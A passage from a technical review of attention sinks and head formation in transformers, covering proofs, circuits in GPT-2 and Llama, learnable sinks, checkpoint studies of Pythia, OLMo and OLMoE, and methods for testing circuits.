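aᵢ₁ ≥ 1 − ε at every position i except the trigger

The sink's weight therefore approaches one as the model's errors approach zero. With several layers, the guarantee is only that at least one layer has such a sink, at one or more positions.

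ReLU attention replaces softmax with aᵢⱼ = max(0, sᵢⱼ) / (i − 1), so the attention weights don't have to sum to one. Ran-Milo constructs a one-layer ReLU model that does the task perfectly and never attends to the start token at non-trigger positions.

### The proof on three tokens

Take three tokens: the start token, an ordinary token z with content (0.9, 0.4), and a trigger t with content (0.3, 0.2). The target is (0, 0) at z and (0.6, 0.3) at t, and no error may exceed 0.01. Suppose the head has no sink and splits its attention at z evenly between the start token and z.

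1. At the start token, the head can attend only to that token, and the target is zero. What the head writes from the start token therefore has a length of at most 0.01.
2. At z, the output is half of what the head writes from the start token plus half of what it writes from z. This must also be within 0.01 of zero, so what it writes from z has a length of at most 0.03.
3. Now replace z with z′, whose content is (0.1, 0.4). If the head splits its attention evenly here too, the same limit of 0.03 applies. But the target at the trigger moves from (0.6, 0.3) to (0.2, 0.3), a change of 0.4.
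4. Swapping z for z′ can change their share of the trigger's output, together with the start token's, by at most 0.06. Even with an error of 0.01 in each case, this covers a change of only 0.08.

The head could also vary how much the trigger attends to itself, but this moves the output only along the direction of what the head writes from t. Because the content has at least two dimensions, some changes to z require the output to move off that line.

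A sink removes the conflict. Suppose the head copies content unchanged and writes nothing from the start token. At z, if the start token scores 5 higher than z, the start token gets a weight of 0.993 and z gets 0.007, so the output is (0.006, 0.003). At the trigger, if the start token scores 5 lower than z and t, they get 0.498 each and the output is (0.598, 0.299). Both outputs are within the limit. ReLU attention can produce exactly the right outputs by giving every token a weight of zero at z, and giving z and t a weight of one half each at the trigger.

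Ran-Milo's trained models behaved as the theorem predicts. On sequences of 16 tokens, a one-layer softmax model put nearly all its attention on the start token at every position except the trigger, while a ReLU model put almost none there. In a softmax model with four layers and four heads per layer, some heads had strong sinks, but at least one had none.

### How far the theorem applies to language models

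The theorem covers models made only of attention layers, without MLPs or residual connections. It also assumes that the worst-case error is close to zero, while language models are trained on average loss and can tolerate a head that writes a little noise. For deep models, it shows only that there must be at least one sink somewhere in the model. Nearly all heads in Llama 3 8B have sinks, so even if the theorem applied to that model, it would not explain why there are so many.

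It is an open question how often natural text requires a head to write exactly nothing. The apostrophe head shows that a trained softmax model works this way, but not that predicting text requires it. In the original gating research, the models' gates were mostly closed, which suggests that heads often benefit from writing little. However, the softmax model trained only on late positions did well with few sinks. If natural text does include tasks that require a head to write nothing, a few sink heads may be enough, or the model may be able to approximate those tasks without predicting much worse.

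A head with nothing to contribute may not need to write zero. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of switching off communication between tokens. In a hard switch, the head writes zero, while in a soft switch it may write information from the current token, which it can do by attending only to that token. The head then works like a small MLP. The researchers found that this pattern, called diagonal attention, is common in trained transformers.

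Súkeník and colleagues strengthen Ran-Milo's result for hard switches. They prove that, under mild conditions, a head is a hard switch if and only if it is a sink. They also don't need Ran-Milo's assumption that any two tokens that can occur together at some positions can also occur together at positions 2 and 3. That assumption is strong for natural language.

Soft switches don't require either pattern, but the researchers prove that sinks need smaller weights in a wide range of settings. This seems plausible, because a sink needs every query to match one key, whereas diagonal attention needs each query to match its own key better than all others. Weight decay should therefore favour sinks, which could help explain why moderately increasing it produced more sinks in Gu and colleagues' runs. But sinks also formed there without weight decay, so smaller weights are at most part of the reason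 they form.

The ReLU result also has a practical limit, because weights that solve a task may be hard to reach by training. *Underscoring the Problem* (Sood, Singh and Bansal, 2026) studies softpick, an alternative to softmax that eliminates sinks by giving some tokens a weight of exactly zero. When every score at a position is negative, all the weights are zero and the scores there receive no gradient. A variant that normalised only over positive scores failed to learn from random initialisation. Ordinary softpick trained, but the 230-million-parameter model never retrieved a number hidden in a long text. Sood and colleagues trained only one model per setting, so the retrieval failure may not be typical.

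### A bias towards concentrated attention in gradient descent

Training may also favour sinks where the task doesn't require them. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) analyses a simplified attention head whose output is Σⱼ sⱼvⱼ, where s is the softmax of a list of scores a. Training adjusts both the scores and the value vectors v. The loss depends only on the sum, so it doesn't directly favour concentrating attention. If the sum should be 2, for example, two tokens with a value of 2 and a weight of one half each give the same loss as one token with a value of 2 and a weight of one.

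The researchers studied gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on a logistic loss, which is the usual loss for classification into two groups. Let uⱼ measure how far token j's value vector points in the direction that lowers the loss. Training then changes the scores and values at these rates:

- score: γ sⱼ (uⱼ − ū)
- value: γ c sⱼ

Here ū is the attention-weighted average of the u's, c is a positive constant, and γ is positive and shrinks as the loss falls. Suppose two tokens start with equal weights and with u at 1.2 and 1.0. The average is 1.1, so the first token's score rises at a rate of 0.05γ and the second token's falls at the same rate. The first token then has more weight, so its value grows faster, which raises its score further. Varre and colleagues prove that all the attention eventually goes to the token that started with the largest u.

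This feedback depends on training the scores and values together, and on softmax comparing each token with the average. The same effect did not appear with sigmoid or ReLU attention. In two-layer transformers trained on an induction task, attention whose weights are positive and sum to one generally produced more sink heads than other forms of attention.

The result is less convincing as an explanation of sinks in language models. When the model had to match a target vector instead of classifying, attention became only partly concentrated. The effect was also weaker when the model had to match a probability distribution, which arguably resembles next-token prediction more closely. And the analysis doesn't explain why attention concentrates on the first token, because it assumes that this token starts with the advantage at every position.

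The token that attracts the most attention in the simplified head also seems unlike a sink. Its value vector grows because it is useful, whereas the first token's value vector in Llama 3 8B is unusually short. The gradient-flow result therefore explains why softmax attention becomes sharp in general better than it explains why heads use a sink to switch off.

### The sink circuit in GPT-2

None of these arguments identifies the weights that make heads attend to the first token. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced them in GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2, each head adds a learned constant vector, the query bias b, to every query. The attention score for token j therefore contains a term that is the same regardless of which position is attending:

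Δⱼ = b · (xⱼ W_K)

The matrix W_K turns the residual stream into keys. Δ is much larger for the first token than for any other. GPT-2's first MLP turns the learned vector for the first position into one with extremely large values in three of its 768 coordinates. In later layers, W_K and the query bias together give unusually large weight to these coordinates.

To test this, the researchers disturbed each part and measured the average attention from the second half of a 40-token text to the first token in layers 4 to 11. Uniform attention would give 0.034.

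| Change to the model | Attention to first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 0.017 |
| Swap the two positions' signals, as transformed by the first MLP | 0.035 |
| Swap the untransformed position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's word embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Skip all MLPs | 0.283 |
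| Remove the key weights for the three large coordinates | 0.367 |
| Remove the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 |

The controls make this good evidence for the circuit, because they show that the first token's identity hardly matters and that later layers depend on the transformed position signal rather than the original vector. But the circuit doesn't fully explain the sink, since the first token still receives about seven times an even share of attention without the query biases. The analysis also covers only the finished model, so it doesn't show when the parts formed or whether they formed together.

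Many architectures with sinks have no query bias, and sinks also form in transformers without MLPs and in transformers without position encodings. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different models build sinks through different circuits, and suggest that sinks meet a structural need that training satisfies with whatever parts are available. The variety of circuits makes it unlikely that any one of these parts causes sinks in general, but it doesn't establish a structural need. A bias in gradient descent could also produce sinks across architectures, using different parts in each.

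### How Llama models mark the first token

Llama models have neither query biases nor learned position vectors. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the first token stands out because it can attend only to itself. Later tokens receive averages of several value vectors, and an average varies less than a single vector. If four independent values each have a variance of 1, their average has a variance of 1/4.

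In Llama 2 7B, the high variance persists through the first layers' output matrix and activates a few neurons with unusually large weights in the early MLP. One of them, neuron 7890, responds strongly to the first token and hardly at all to later ones. It writes mainly to a few coordinates of the residual stream, including coordinate 2533. After normalisation, that coordinate is about 263 times the average size, so the first token's key points in nearly the same direction whatever the token is. Many heads produce queries that match this direction.

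When Li and colleagues prevented the token at index 10 from attending to earlier tokens, it became a new sink. Amplifying the token's deviation from an average value vector also made it a sink, but enlarging the whole vector by the same factor did not, so size alone can't explain the effect.

*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi et al., 2026) repeats the attention test on five models. It removes the start token and forces the 16th token to attend only to itself in every layer.

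| Model | Sink heads on the 16th token, normally | When it attends only to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.7% | 15.1% |

Changing the position encoded in the first token's key had little effect on the sink in most of the models and did not substantially weaken it in any. Llama's sink disappears when a text repeats a single token, which also fits the averaging account, because averaging identical vectors gives the same vector.

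Mistral relies more on the start token than Llama 2 7B does. When Kiya and colleagues swapped that token with the 16th in Mistral, the share of heads with a sink on the first position fell from 98.3 to 16.8 per cent, and 63.8 per cent had a sink on the start token's new position. After the same swap in Llama 2 7B, 91.8 per cent of heads had a sink on the first position and 76.0 per cent had one on the start token's new position.

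The GPT-2 and Llama circuits start from different signals, but both use an early MLP to turn the signal into a few very large coordinates that the keys respond to. Sinks may not need even this shared step. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing how gradients flow through the value vectors suppressed these large activations but left the sinks in place.

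In the averaging account, the architecture helps explain which token becomes the sink, because the first token can attend only to itself. Training still has to produce the neurons and queries that use this restriction.

Li and colleagues also trained models of 152 million parameters that rescaled each head's output to a standard size. This suppressed sinks and lowered the average validation loss over four seeds from 2.78 to 2.74. They attribute the result to removing the difference in variance. But the rescaling also enlarges small outputs, so attending to a token with a short value vector no longer switches a head off. The result fits both their account and the explanation that heads use sinks to write nothing. Since the loss fell, switching heads off in this way can't have been essential at that size.

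### A learnable sink that did not replace the first token

If heads attend to the first token only because softmax gives them nowhere else to put unneeded attention, they should stop doing so when given a purpose-built alternative. Each head in OpenAI's gpt-oss models has one such alternative, a learned number called a learnable sink that absorbs attention.

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, tested the same design on a model with 10.5 billion parameters, about 1.5 billion of them active for each token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the learnable sink received most of the sink-like attention in some heads. In several others, the first token still received substantial attention, especially where the learnable sink received little. Perplexity on text from agent tasks did not consistently improve, so MiniMax left the learnable sink out of its final design.

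The theorem can't explain the remaining first-token sinks because its proof assumes that the attention weights on real tokens sum to at least some fixed positive amount, which need not be true in a model with a learnable sink. In earlier experiments, adding a similar extra key eliminated first-token sinks, but those models had only about 60 million parameters.

The persistence is odd because the two kinds of sink can do the same job. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that if the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is approximately:

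(1 − aᵢ₁) × (the output if the head attended only to the other tokens)

A learnable sink scales the output in the same way.

A learnable sink's score is the same for every input, while the first token's score depends on the query. To switch off using the learnable sink, a head therefore has to lower the scores of all the real tokens, whereas using the first token only requires a query that matches that token's key. The early layers may also mark the first token so distinctly that many heads learn to use it before they learn to use the learnable sink.

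Some heads may also need to write a constant vector instead of nothing. *Attention Sink in Transformers* lists this as a separate explanation, in which the sink acts as an implicit bias. The learnable sink can't do this because it has no value vector. Lai and colleagues do not report the lengths of the first token's value vectors. Short vectors would suggest that the heads still use the first token to switch off, and long ones that they read something from it, as some heads in gpt-oss-20b seem to do.

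MiniMax also tested whether its models needed a built-in preference for the start of the text. In its sparse attention, each position reads only 16 blocks of 128 tokens, and early versions always included the first block. When MiniMax removed this rule, the models still learned to attend to the start of the text, and most benchmark scores hardly changed.

Softmax does not require heads to attend to the first token once the design provides an alternative. The first-token sinks in MiniMax's model must therefore have another cause, such as ease of learning or a need for a constant output. To separate these causes, researchers could retrain the model with a learnable sink whose score depends on the query, and then with one that also has its own value vector. If the first-token sinks disappear in only one of these runs, that would indicate what function they served.

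## The same head types in three 1B models, followed through training

Researchers can also study why heads form by checking when a type of head appears in models that other people trained. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Yongzhong Xu followed induction heads and attention sinks through the training of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, at about ten checkpoints each (eight for OLMoE). Xu concludes that sinks are absent from the first two layers because of the architecture.

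### Scoring a head by where it attends

The test uses 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each contains a random token pair A B among filler and ends with a second A. At the last position, Xu measures each head's attention to several targets, including B, the first token and the earlier A. A head's selectivity for a target is its attention to that target divided by its average attention to the other positions. For example, a head that puts 0.2 of its attention on B and spreads the remaining 0.8 over the other 255 positions has a selectivity of 0.2 / (0.8/255), or about 64.

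The definition comes from a companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), but the formula printed there divides by a fixed number instead of the measured average. With one target among 256 tokens, that formula can't give more than 255, yet the paper reports a score of 98 million for one previous-token head. The published attention weights fit the version that divides by the measured average.

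A head counts as an induction head if its selectivity is at least 50, which means about 16 per cent of its attention goes to B. It counts as a sink head if its selectivity for the first token is at least 30, or about 10 per cent of its attention, and no other target scores higher. Gu and colleagues required an average of 30 per cent of attention on the first token, so the two sets of sink percentages aren't comparable.

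To measure how high the score gets by chance, Xu replaced B with a random position and recomputed the score 500 times per model. At five checkpoints of Pythia 1B, the 99th percentile of these null scores stayed between 1.45 and 2.08, far below 50. The highest null score varied from 7 to 767, and at three of the five checkpoints it exceeded the best real induction score. Random positions occasionally fall where a head attends strongly for some other reason, so a high score should be confirmed by ablation. Xu reports this calibration only for induction, not for the sink counts.

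The ablations support the induction scores in two of the three models. In Pythia 1B, zeroing the three selected heads cut accuracy at predicting B from 4.05 to 0.25 per cent, while zeroing random heads in the same layers raised it to 4.40. In OLMo, zeroing the selected heads cut accuracy from 1.00 to 0.05 per cent, while zeroing random heads raised it to 2.20. In OLMoE, zeroing four selected heads cut accuracy from 4.80 per cent to 0, but zeroing random heads also cut it to 1.30. All three models had low accuracy before ablation, and OLMo's 1.00 per cent is only 20 correct answers out of 2,000.

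### Induction heads form before most sinks

The share of heads that are sinks rose gradually in Pythia and OLMoE and much more steeply in OLMo:

| Training tokens | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 10.9% | – | – |
| 20–23 billion | 29.7% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| 80 billion | 46.1% | – | – |
| 104–117 billion | – | 7.4% | 42.2% |
| 264 billion | – | 70.3% | – |
| 300–419 billion | 57.8% | – | 50.8% |
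| 838 billion | – | – | 69.9% |
| 1.4–1.7 trillion | – | 80.9% | 71.5% |
| 3.0–3.4 trillion | – | 80.9% | 74.2% |
| 5.1 trillion | – | – | 75.8% |

OLMo had at least three induction heads by 23 billion tokens, and OLMoE had at least three by its first public checkpoint, at 20 billion. Sinks did not make up half of all heads until 264 billion tokens in OLMo and 419 billion in OLMoE, about 11 and 21 times as many tokens.

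These ratios compare when the first few induction heads appeared with when half of all heads had become sinks, so they don't show which type started first. In OLMoE, nine heads were already sinks at 20 billion tokens. In Pythia, the first sinks and the first three induction heads both appeared between 1 and 6 billion tokens. The order is clear only in OLMo, which had induction heads at 23 billion tokens and still had no sinks at 52 billion. But the paper is inconsistent about OLMo's first sink, which its text puts at 10 billion tokens and its table of counts puts at 117 billion.

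Still, most sinks form long after the induction heads, so the two types probably don't result from a single change in the model. This also makes it unlikely that most sinks are a by-product of learning induction.

Xu describes OLMo's jump from 7 to 70 per cent as a sharp transition between adjacent published checkpoints. But according to the Allen Institute for AI's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024), there is a checkpoint for every 1,000 steps, which would put 69 more between these two. The interval covers 147 billion tokens, about half of Pythia's whole training run. OLMo's rise is steeper than OLMoE's even after allowing for checkpoint spacing, but scoring the intermediate checkpoints would show whether it was sudden.

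### Neither comparison isolates data or architecture

Xu treats Pythia and OLMo as a comparison of training data, and OLMo and OLMoE as a comparison of architecture. The second comparison assumes that both models were trained on DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages. According to AI2, however, OLMo 1B was trained on a different collection, Dolma 1.7. DCLM makes up about 95 per cent of OLMoE's training text, by the token counts in *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024). They also state that OLMoE differs from the OLMo models in its architecture, dataset and several training settings.

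| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | The Pile | Dolma 1.7 | Mostly DCLM |
| Training tokens | 0.3 trillion | 3.05 trillion | 5.1 trillion |
| Tokens per update | 2.1 million | 2.1 million | 4.2 million |
| Attention heads | 16 layers of 8 | 16 layers of 16 | 16 layers of 16 |
| Attention and MLP within a layer | In parallel | One after the other | One after the other |
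| MLPs per layer | 1 | 1 | 64 small ones, 8 active per token |
| Training loss | Next token | Next token | Next token plus two terms for the router |

The tokeniser matters least, since all three models use the GPT-NeoX tokeniser or a close variant. OLMoE normalises its queries and keys before comparing them, a difference that is missing from the table and may matter more. The sinks in GPT-2 and Llama depend on unusual keys that many queries match, so this normalisation could affect sinks directly, whether or not the model has experts.

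The models' different token budgets also make the final percentages hard to compare. Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens, a tenth of OLMo's total. According to AI2's model card, *OLMoE 1B 7B 0924* (2024), OLMoE's final checkpoint had a separate last phase of 100 billion tokens, during which the learning rate fell to zero.

Xu's conclusion that a mixture of experts reduces the number of sinks and makes their growth more gradual therefore has little support. Muennighoff and colleagues trained dense and mixture-of-experts models for a controlled comparison. If the weights of those models are available, scoring their heads would come much closer to isolating the effect of the architecture.

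Findings that hold in all three models are more convincing because the models differ in so many ways. But each model is a single training run, and all three are transformers trained to predict mostly English text, so their agreement can't show whether a finding comes from the shared training incentive or the shared architecture.

### Why the first two layers have no sinks

In all three models, Xu found no sink heads in layer 0 or 1 at any checkpoint. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* calls this an architectural floor and "not a learned outcome", because it holds throughout training.

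A constant count is weak evidence for that conclusion. The sink counts would also stay at zero if attending to the first token never lowered the loss in those layers. Pythia's layers 2 and 3 have no sinks at any checkpoint either, but in OLMo, 14 of the 16 heads in layer 2 and all 16 in layer 3 end up as sinks, so the architecture can't generally prevent sinks at that depth.

The score also has a threshold, so a head in layer 0 with a selectivity of 20 for the first token would count as having no sink, even though it gives that token 20 times the average attention. Publishing the scores themselves would show whether these layers have no preference for the first token or a weak one.

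Transformers can form sinks in their first layers. The one-layer softmax model that Ran-Milo trained put nearly all its attention on a start token at most positions. Llama 3 models do something similar. Peng and colleagues report the share of sink heads averaged over all layers, over all but the first, and so on. Multiplying each average by the number of layers it covers gives a total, and the difference between successive totals is the share in a single layer. For the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the share in layer 0 is 32 × 93.69 − 31 × 95.52, or about 37 per cent.

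| Model | Layer 0, with start token | Layer 1, with start token | Layers 0 and 1, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 99% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78% | 100% | 0% |

Removing the start token eliminates the sinks in the first two layers and hardly changes those in later layers. This suggests a more specific explanation of Xu's result. Pythia has no start token, and Xu's test sequences begin with filler, so the first token could be anything. A first-layer head in a model with relative positions uses only the tokens' embeddings and the distances between them, which makes an arbitrary first token hard to recognise as the first.

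The first token becomes easier to recognise with depth, because it can attend only to itself and so has an unusually consistent attention output. In Llama 3.1 8B, Peng and colleagues found that the MLPs of the first two layers turn this output into a large vector that points in nearly the same direction for every text, which heads from layer 2 onwards can easily detect. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that GPT-2's sink also depends on the first MLP, which comes after the first attention layer.

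On this account, the architecture contributes to the floor only when there is no start token. The account also casts doubt on Xu's explanation that sinks become useful only after earlier layers have mixed information between tokens. A lack of incentive may still be part of the answer. Xu cites an observation that heads in the first two layers of Llama 2 7B, which has a start token, mostly attend to nearby tokens. Being able to recognise the first token may therefore not be enough to make early heads use it as a sink.

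Two experiments could distinguish between the explanations. The first would take a finished Pythia model and train only layers 0 and 1 to attend to the first token. If they could do this on new text, the architecture would allow sinks there, and a lack of incentive would be the likelier explanation for their absence. The second would retrain Pythia, changing only the data so that every text began with the same start token. If sinks then formed in the first two layers, the obstacle had been recognising the first token. If not, sinks were probably not useful there.

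### Induction heads change and sink heads stay

The heads that first perform induction are often not the ones that perform it at the end of training. Xu measures the overlap between these two sets by dividing the number of heads in both by the number in at least one. The overlap is 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo, and 0.29 in OLMoE.

The overlaps are similar for different reasons. In Pythia, five heads passed the threshold at 6 billion tokens, and two of them were among the final three, so the two sets shared two of six distinct heads. In OLMoE, two of the five early heads were among the final four, an overlap of two in seven. In OLMo, the first head to pass was still there at the end and two others had joined it, so the overlap is only one in three even though the original circuit lost no heads.

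Some of the changes were large. The two most selective early heads in OLMoE, L7H15 and L6H1, fell from 165 to 3 and from 156 to 1, while L9H8 rose from 25 to 165.

Losing the attention pattern did not always end a head's contribution. Xu zeroed the declining heads and measured the change in accuracy at predicting B:

| Heads zeroed | What they became | Early in training | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
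| Pythia's three declining heads | Sinks | −10.2 points | +0.3 points |
| OLMoE's three declining heads | One sink, two duplicate-token heads | −10.3 points | −4.0 points |
| OLMoE's L10H2 alone | Sink | – | −0.3 points |
| OLMoE's L6H1 alone | Duplicate-token head | – | −3.1 points |

A duplicate-token head attends from the second A to the first A instead of to B. The standard two-head induction circuit doesn't need one, so OLMoE may do part of the task in another way. L3H15, a duplicate-token head that never scored above 1 for induction, also mattered, since zeroing it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. A search for the induction pattern alone would miss such heads. But Xu saw a head change from induction to duplicate-token attention only in OLMoE, where final accuracy was under 5 per cent, so small absolute changes look large.

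The table also complicates Xu's claim that the induction ability is stable while its heads change. An ablation can't remove more accuracy than the model has, so Pythia must have scored at least 10.2 per cent early on, compared with 4.05 per cent at the end. OLMoE fell from at least 10.3 to 4.80 per cent. The ability persisted but became weaker on random tokens. This doesn't necessarily mean the models got worse at using repetition in ordinary text, where other evidence also helps predict the next word.

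Sink heads accumulated, and none disappeared between the sampled checkpoints. At the stricter threshold of 50 that Xu used for induction heads, their number grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE. Sinks may persist because they remain useful, but they may also be hard for gradient descent to undo. In the simplified attention head that Varre and colleagues studied, a token's score changes at a rate proportional to its attention weight, so if the first token gets nearly all the attention, the other tokens' scores barely change.

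Changing the training text does not necessarily replace the heads. Xu followed a GPT-2-style model of 124 million parameters as its training text changed from FineWeb to OpenWebText. The same five heads passed the induction threshold before and after, and the share of sink heads stayed at 20.1 per cent. Xu takes this as evidence that the method detects structure rather than the statistics of one corpus. However, both collections are English web text and presumably reward copying about equally, so we would expect the same result if training incentives produced the heads.

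### Earlier evidence from Pythia

Tigges and colleagues had already seen heads change while their function persisted. In 2024, they searched for circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using checkpoints spanning all 300 billion training tokens. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance on a task. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than, subject-verb agreement and choosing a pronoun of the right gender.

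The same types of head appeared at similar points in models of different sizes. Induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, and name movers between 2 and 8 billion. Copy suppression heads appeared over about the same period, though their strength and speed of development varied more. The models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters improved on IOI about as slowly as the one with 160 million, so larger models did not always learn sooner.

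Individual heads were less stable. In Pythia 160M, L4H6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. L5H9 was the main successor head, which raises the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost that function late in training as L11H0 acquired it.

To test whether the algorithm had also changed, Tigges and colleagues identified the steps of the finished IOI circuit and measured each step's importance at earlier checkpoints. They divided the effect of disabling the heads responsible for a step by the effect of disabling every head that could have influenced the same target. For example, if disabling the responsible heads changed the logit difference by 3 and disabling all the candidates changed it by 4, the score would be 75 per cent. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the scores were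 generally above 50 per cent and did not shift dramatically once the circuit had formed. For the last step, which the name movers and copy suppression heads perform, they were above 70 per cent.

This is good evidence that the final algorithm was in use long before the end of training. But Tigges and colleagues applied the scores only to checkpoints where every type of head was already present, so they would not have detected an earlier, different algorithm. The similar timing across sizes could come from the architecture, the training text or the batch size, which are the same for all Pythia models. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn the most frequent tasks first, which would make the data responsible, but we can't establish this from a single model family. Xu's results extend the observation about changing heads to two other models, though only for induction.

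### Why changing heads point to an incentive

In Pythia 1B, L4H4 had a selectivity of 1.0 for induction after the first training step, the value expected if attention were spread evenly, and 172 at 6 billion tokens. Other heads acquired the induction pattern later, while some of the first heads to acquire it lost it. If the architecture had built induction into particular heads, those heads should have performed it from the start and kept doing so. The training loss can account for these changes because it depends on the model's predictions, regardless of which head produces them, so one head can replace another without the model losing the ability.

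The heads that learn a task can also differ between training runs of the same model. Xu trained a model with 51 million parameters from six seeds on children's stories that sometimes contained a codeword to recall later. In one run, removing four heads in the first layer lowered accuracy from 84.3 to 15.1 per cent, while removing all 32 heads in the last two layers lowered it only to 82.6. In another run, removing four heads in the last two layers lowered accuracy from 52.6 to 27.3 per cent. Both runs used the same architecture, so it did not determine which heads learned the task or how deep in the network they were.

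The architecture could still force the function to develop. If standard attention offered only one practical way to continue a repeated pair, every model that learned to do so would need induction heads, but any suitable heads could do the job, and which ones did could change during training. An incentive without that constraint would produce the same changes.

OLMoE's duplicate-token heads are weak evidence that standard attention offers more than one way to continue repeated pairs, because they worked alongside ordinary induction heads. A standard transformer that copied equally well without any head attending from the second A to B would be stronger evidence. Researchers could look for one by training a model with a penalty on that attention pattern. If the model still learned to continue repeated pairs, the architecture would not force induction heads to form.

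## How to test a circuit across model families and checkpoints

Blocking an attention pattern during training is the most direct way to find out whether a model needs it. But retraining takes a lot of compute, and a researcher who has picked the wrong heads or mistaken noise for an effect will learn little from it. This table therefore starts with the steps that take less compute.

| Step | Wrong conclusion it helps to prevent |
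|---|---|
| 1. Define the motif by function | A model lacks the motif because its L10H7 does something else |
| 2. Select heads on one set of prompts and evaluate them on another | Heads with a lucky score have a real effect |
| 3. Repeat the measurement with another ablation and metric | A head harms the model, when the ablation does |
| 4. Compare with random weights and with matched random heads | Training produced the pattern, or these heads matter more than their neighbours |
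| 5. Score all heads at every checkpoint, and trace the final heads backward | A function appeared late, when other heads performed it earlier |
| 6. Repeat over seeds | An accident of one run is a property of the design |
| 7. Compare families that differ in one respect | The architecture explains a difference that the data caused |
| 8. Measure the loss on ordinary text | A head is harmful in general because it is harmful on one task |
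| 9. Change the data, loss or architecture and retrain | A head formed because of the benefit it has now |

### Defining the motif and picking its heads

A functional definition describes what a head reads and writes in terms that apply to any model. For copy suppression, the definition can use the three steps that McDougall and colleagues identified, which run from the copied prediction to the lowered logit. A researcher can score every head in any transformer on these steps, but must also check the head's causal effect. Tigges and colleagues, for example, counted a head as part of the IOI circuit only if it passed a test of its function and ablating it lowered the logit difference.

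A threshold that suits one model may not suit another. Xu set the threshold for induction heads at 50 using Pythia 410M. In Pythia 1B, that threshold selects only three of the circuit's six heads, while a threshold of 30 selects all six. Adding up the scores of all heads partly avoids this problem and also allows for models that divide a function among more heads.

After choosing the heads, the researcher should fix the list and test it on new prompts. Suppose none of a model's 144 heads affects a task and each measured effect is noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest measured effect will still average about 0.26, but the same head's expected effect on new prompts is zero. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites research in which explanations looked faithful on the data used to find them but failed on other data.

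A circuit test needs new sentence templates as well as new names, because the template can affect which circuit a model uses. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 Small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Five hundred prompts built from five templates may therefore be closer to five independent observations than to 500.

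Dahiya and Blondin allowed for this by resampling templates first and then prompts within each template. Under this stricter calculation, replacing the copying heads still had an effect in all four Pythia models. When they also required the correct name to gain relative to an unrelated third name, the effect was clearly above zero only in the official 160M and 410M models.

### Choosing an ablation and a metric

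In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda showed that a search can easily miss a suppressing head. They took IOI prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to", changed the second "Mary" to "John", and then restored the original output of one head at a time in GPT-2 Small.

On the changed prompts, the original answer, "John", had an average probability of only 0.03. Restoring a negative head lowers that probability, but by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which meant a drop of 0.027 or more. L11H10, a known negative head, produced a drop of 0.022, so it was not detected. It was detected when they measured the logit difference, which has no lower bound.

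The method of corrupting the prompt also mattered. Adding random noise to the embedding of the second name instead of replacing it made L0H10 appear to harm the model. This first-layer head normally helps with the task by attending from the second mention to the first, but its attention pattern largely disappeared under the noise. Later heads also behaved abnormally. The name movers usually put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name, but with noise they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other.

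Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words with similar ones and measuring the logit difference. They also suggest varying which words are replaced. Changing the second mention of the repeated name revealed at most one of the three name mover heads, while changing the two names at the start of the sentence revealed all three with almost every technique.

Each type of ablation compares the model with a different altered version of itself, so none is neutral. If a head seems harmful under zero ablation but not when its output is replaced with its output on a similar prompt, the researcher hasn't yet shown that the head suppresses anything.

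### How much discovered circuits vary

Many researchers now find circuits automatically, using software that treats the connections between components as edges in a graph, estimates how much each edge matters, and keeps the most important ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) tested how stable the results are by drawing 100 new samples from the same set of prompts and repeating the search on each. The tests covered three tasks in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B.

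The average Jaccard index between circuits (shared edges as a fraction of all edges in either circuit) was 0.561. Two 100-edge circuits that shared 72 edges would score about the same. Part of the variation comes from the model itself. Even when Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of every edge exactly in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of these effects between prompts was often about half the mean.

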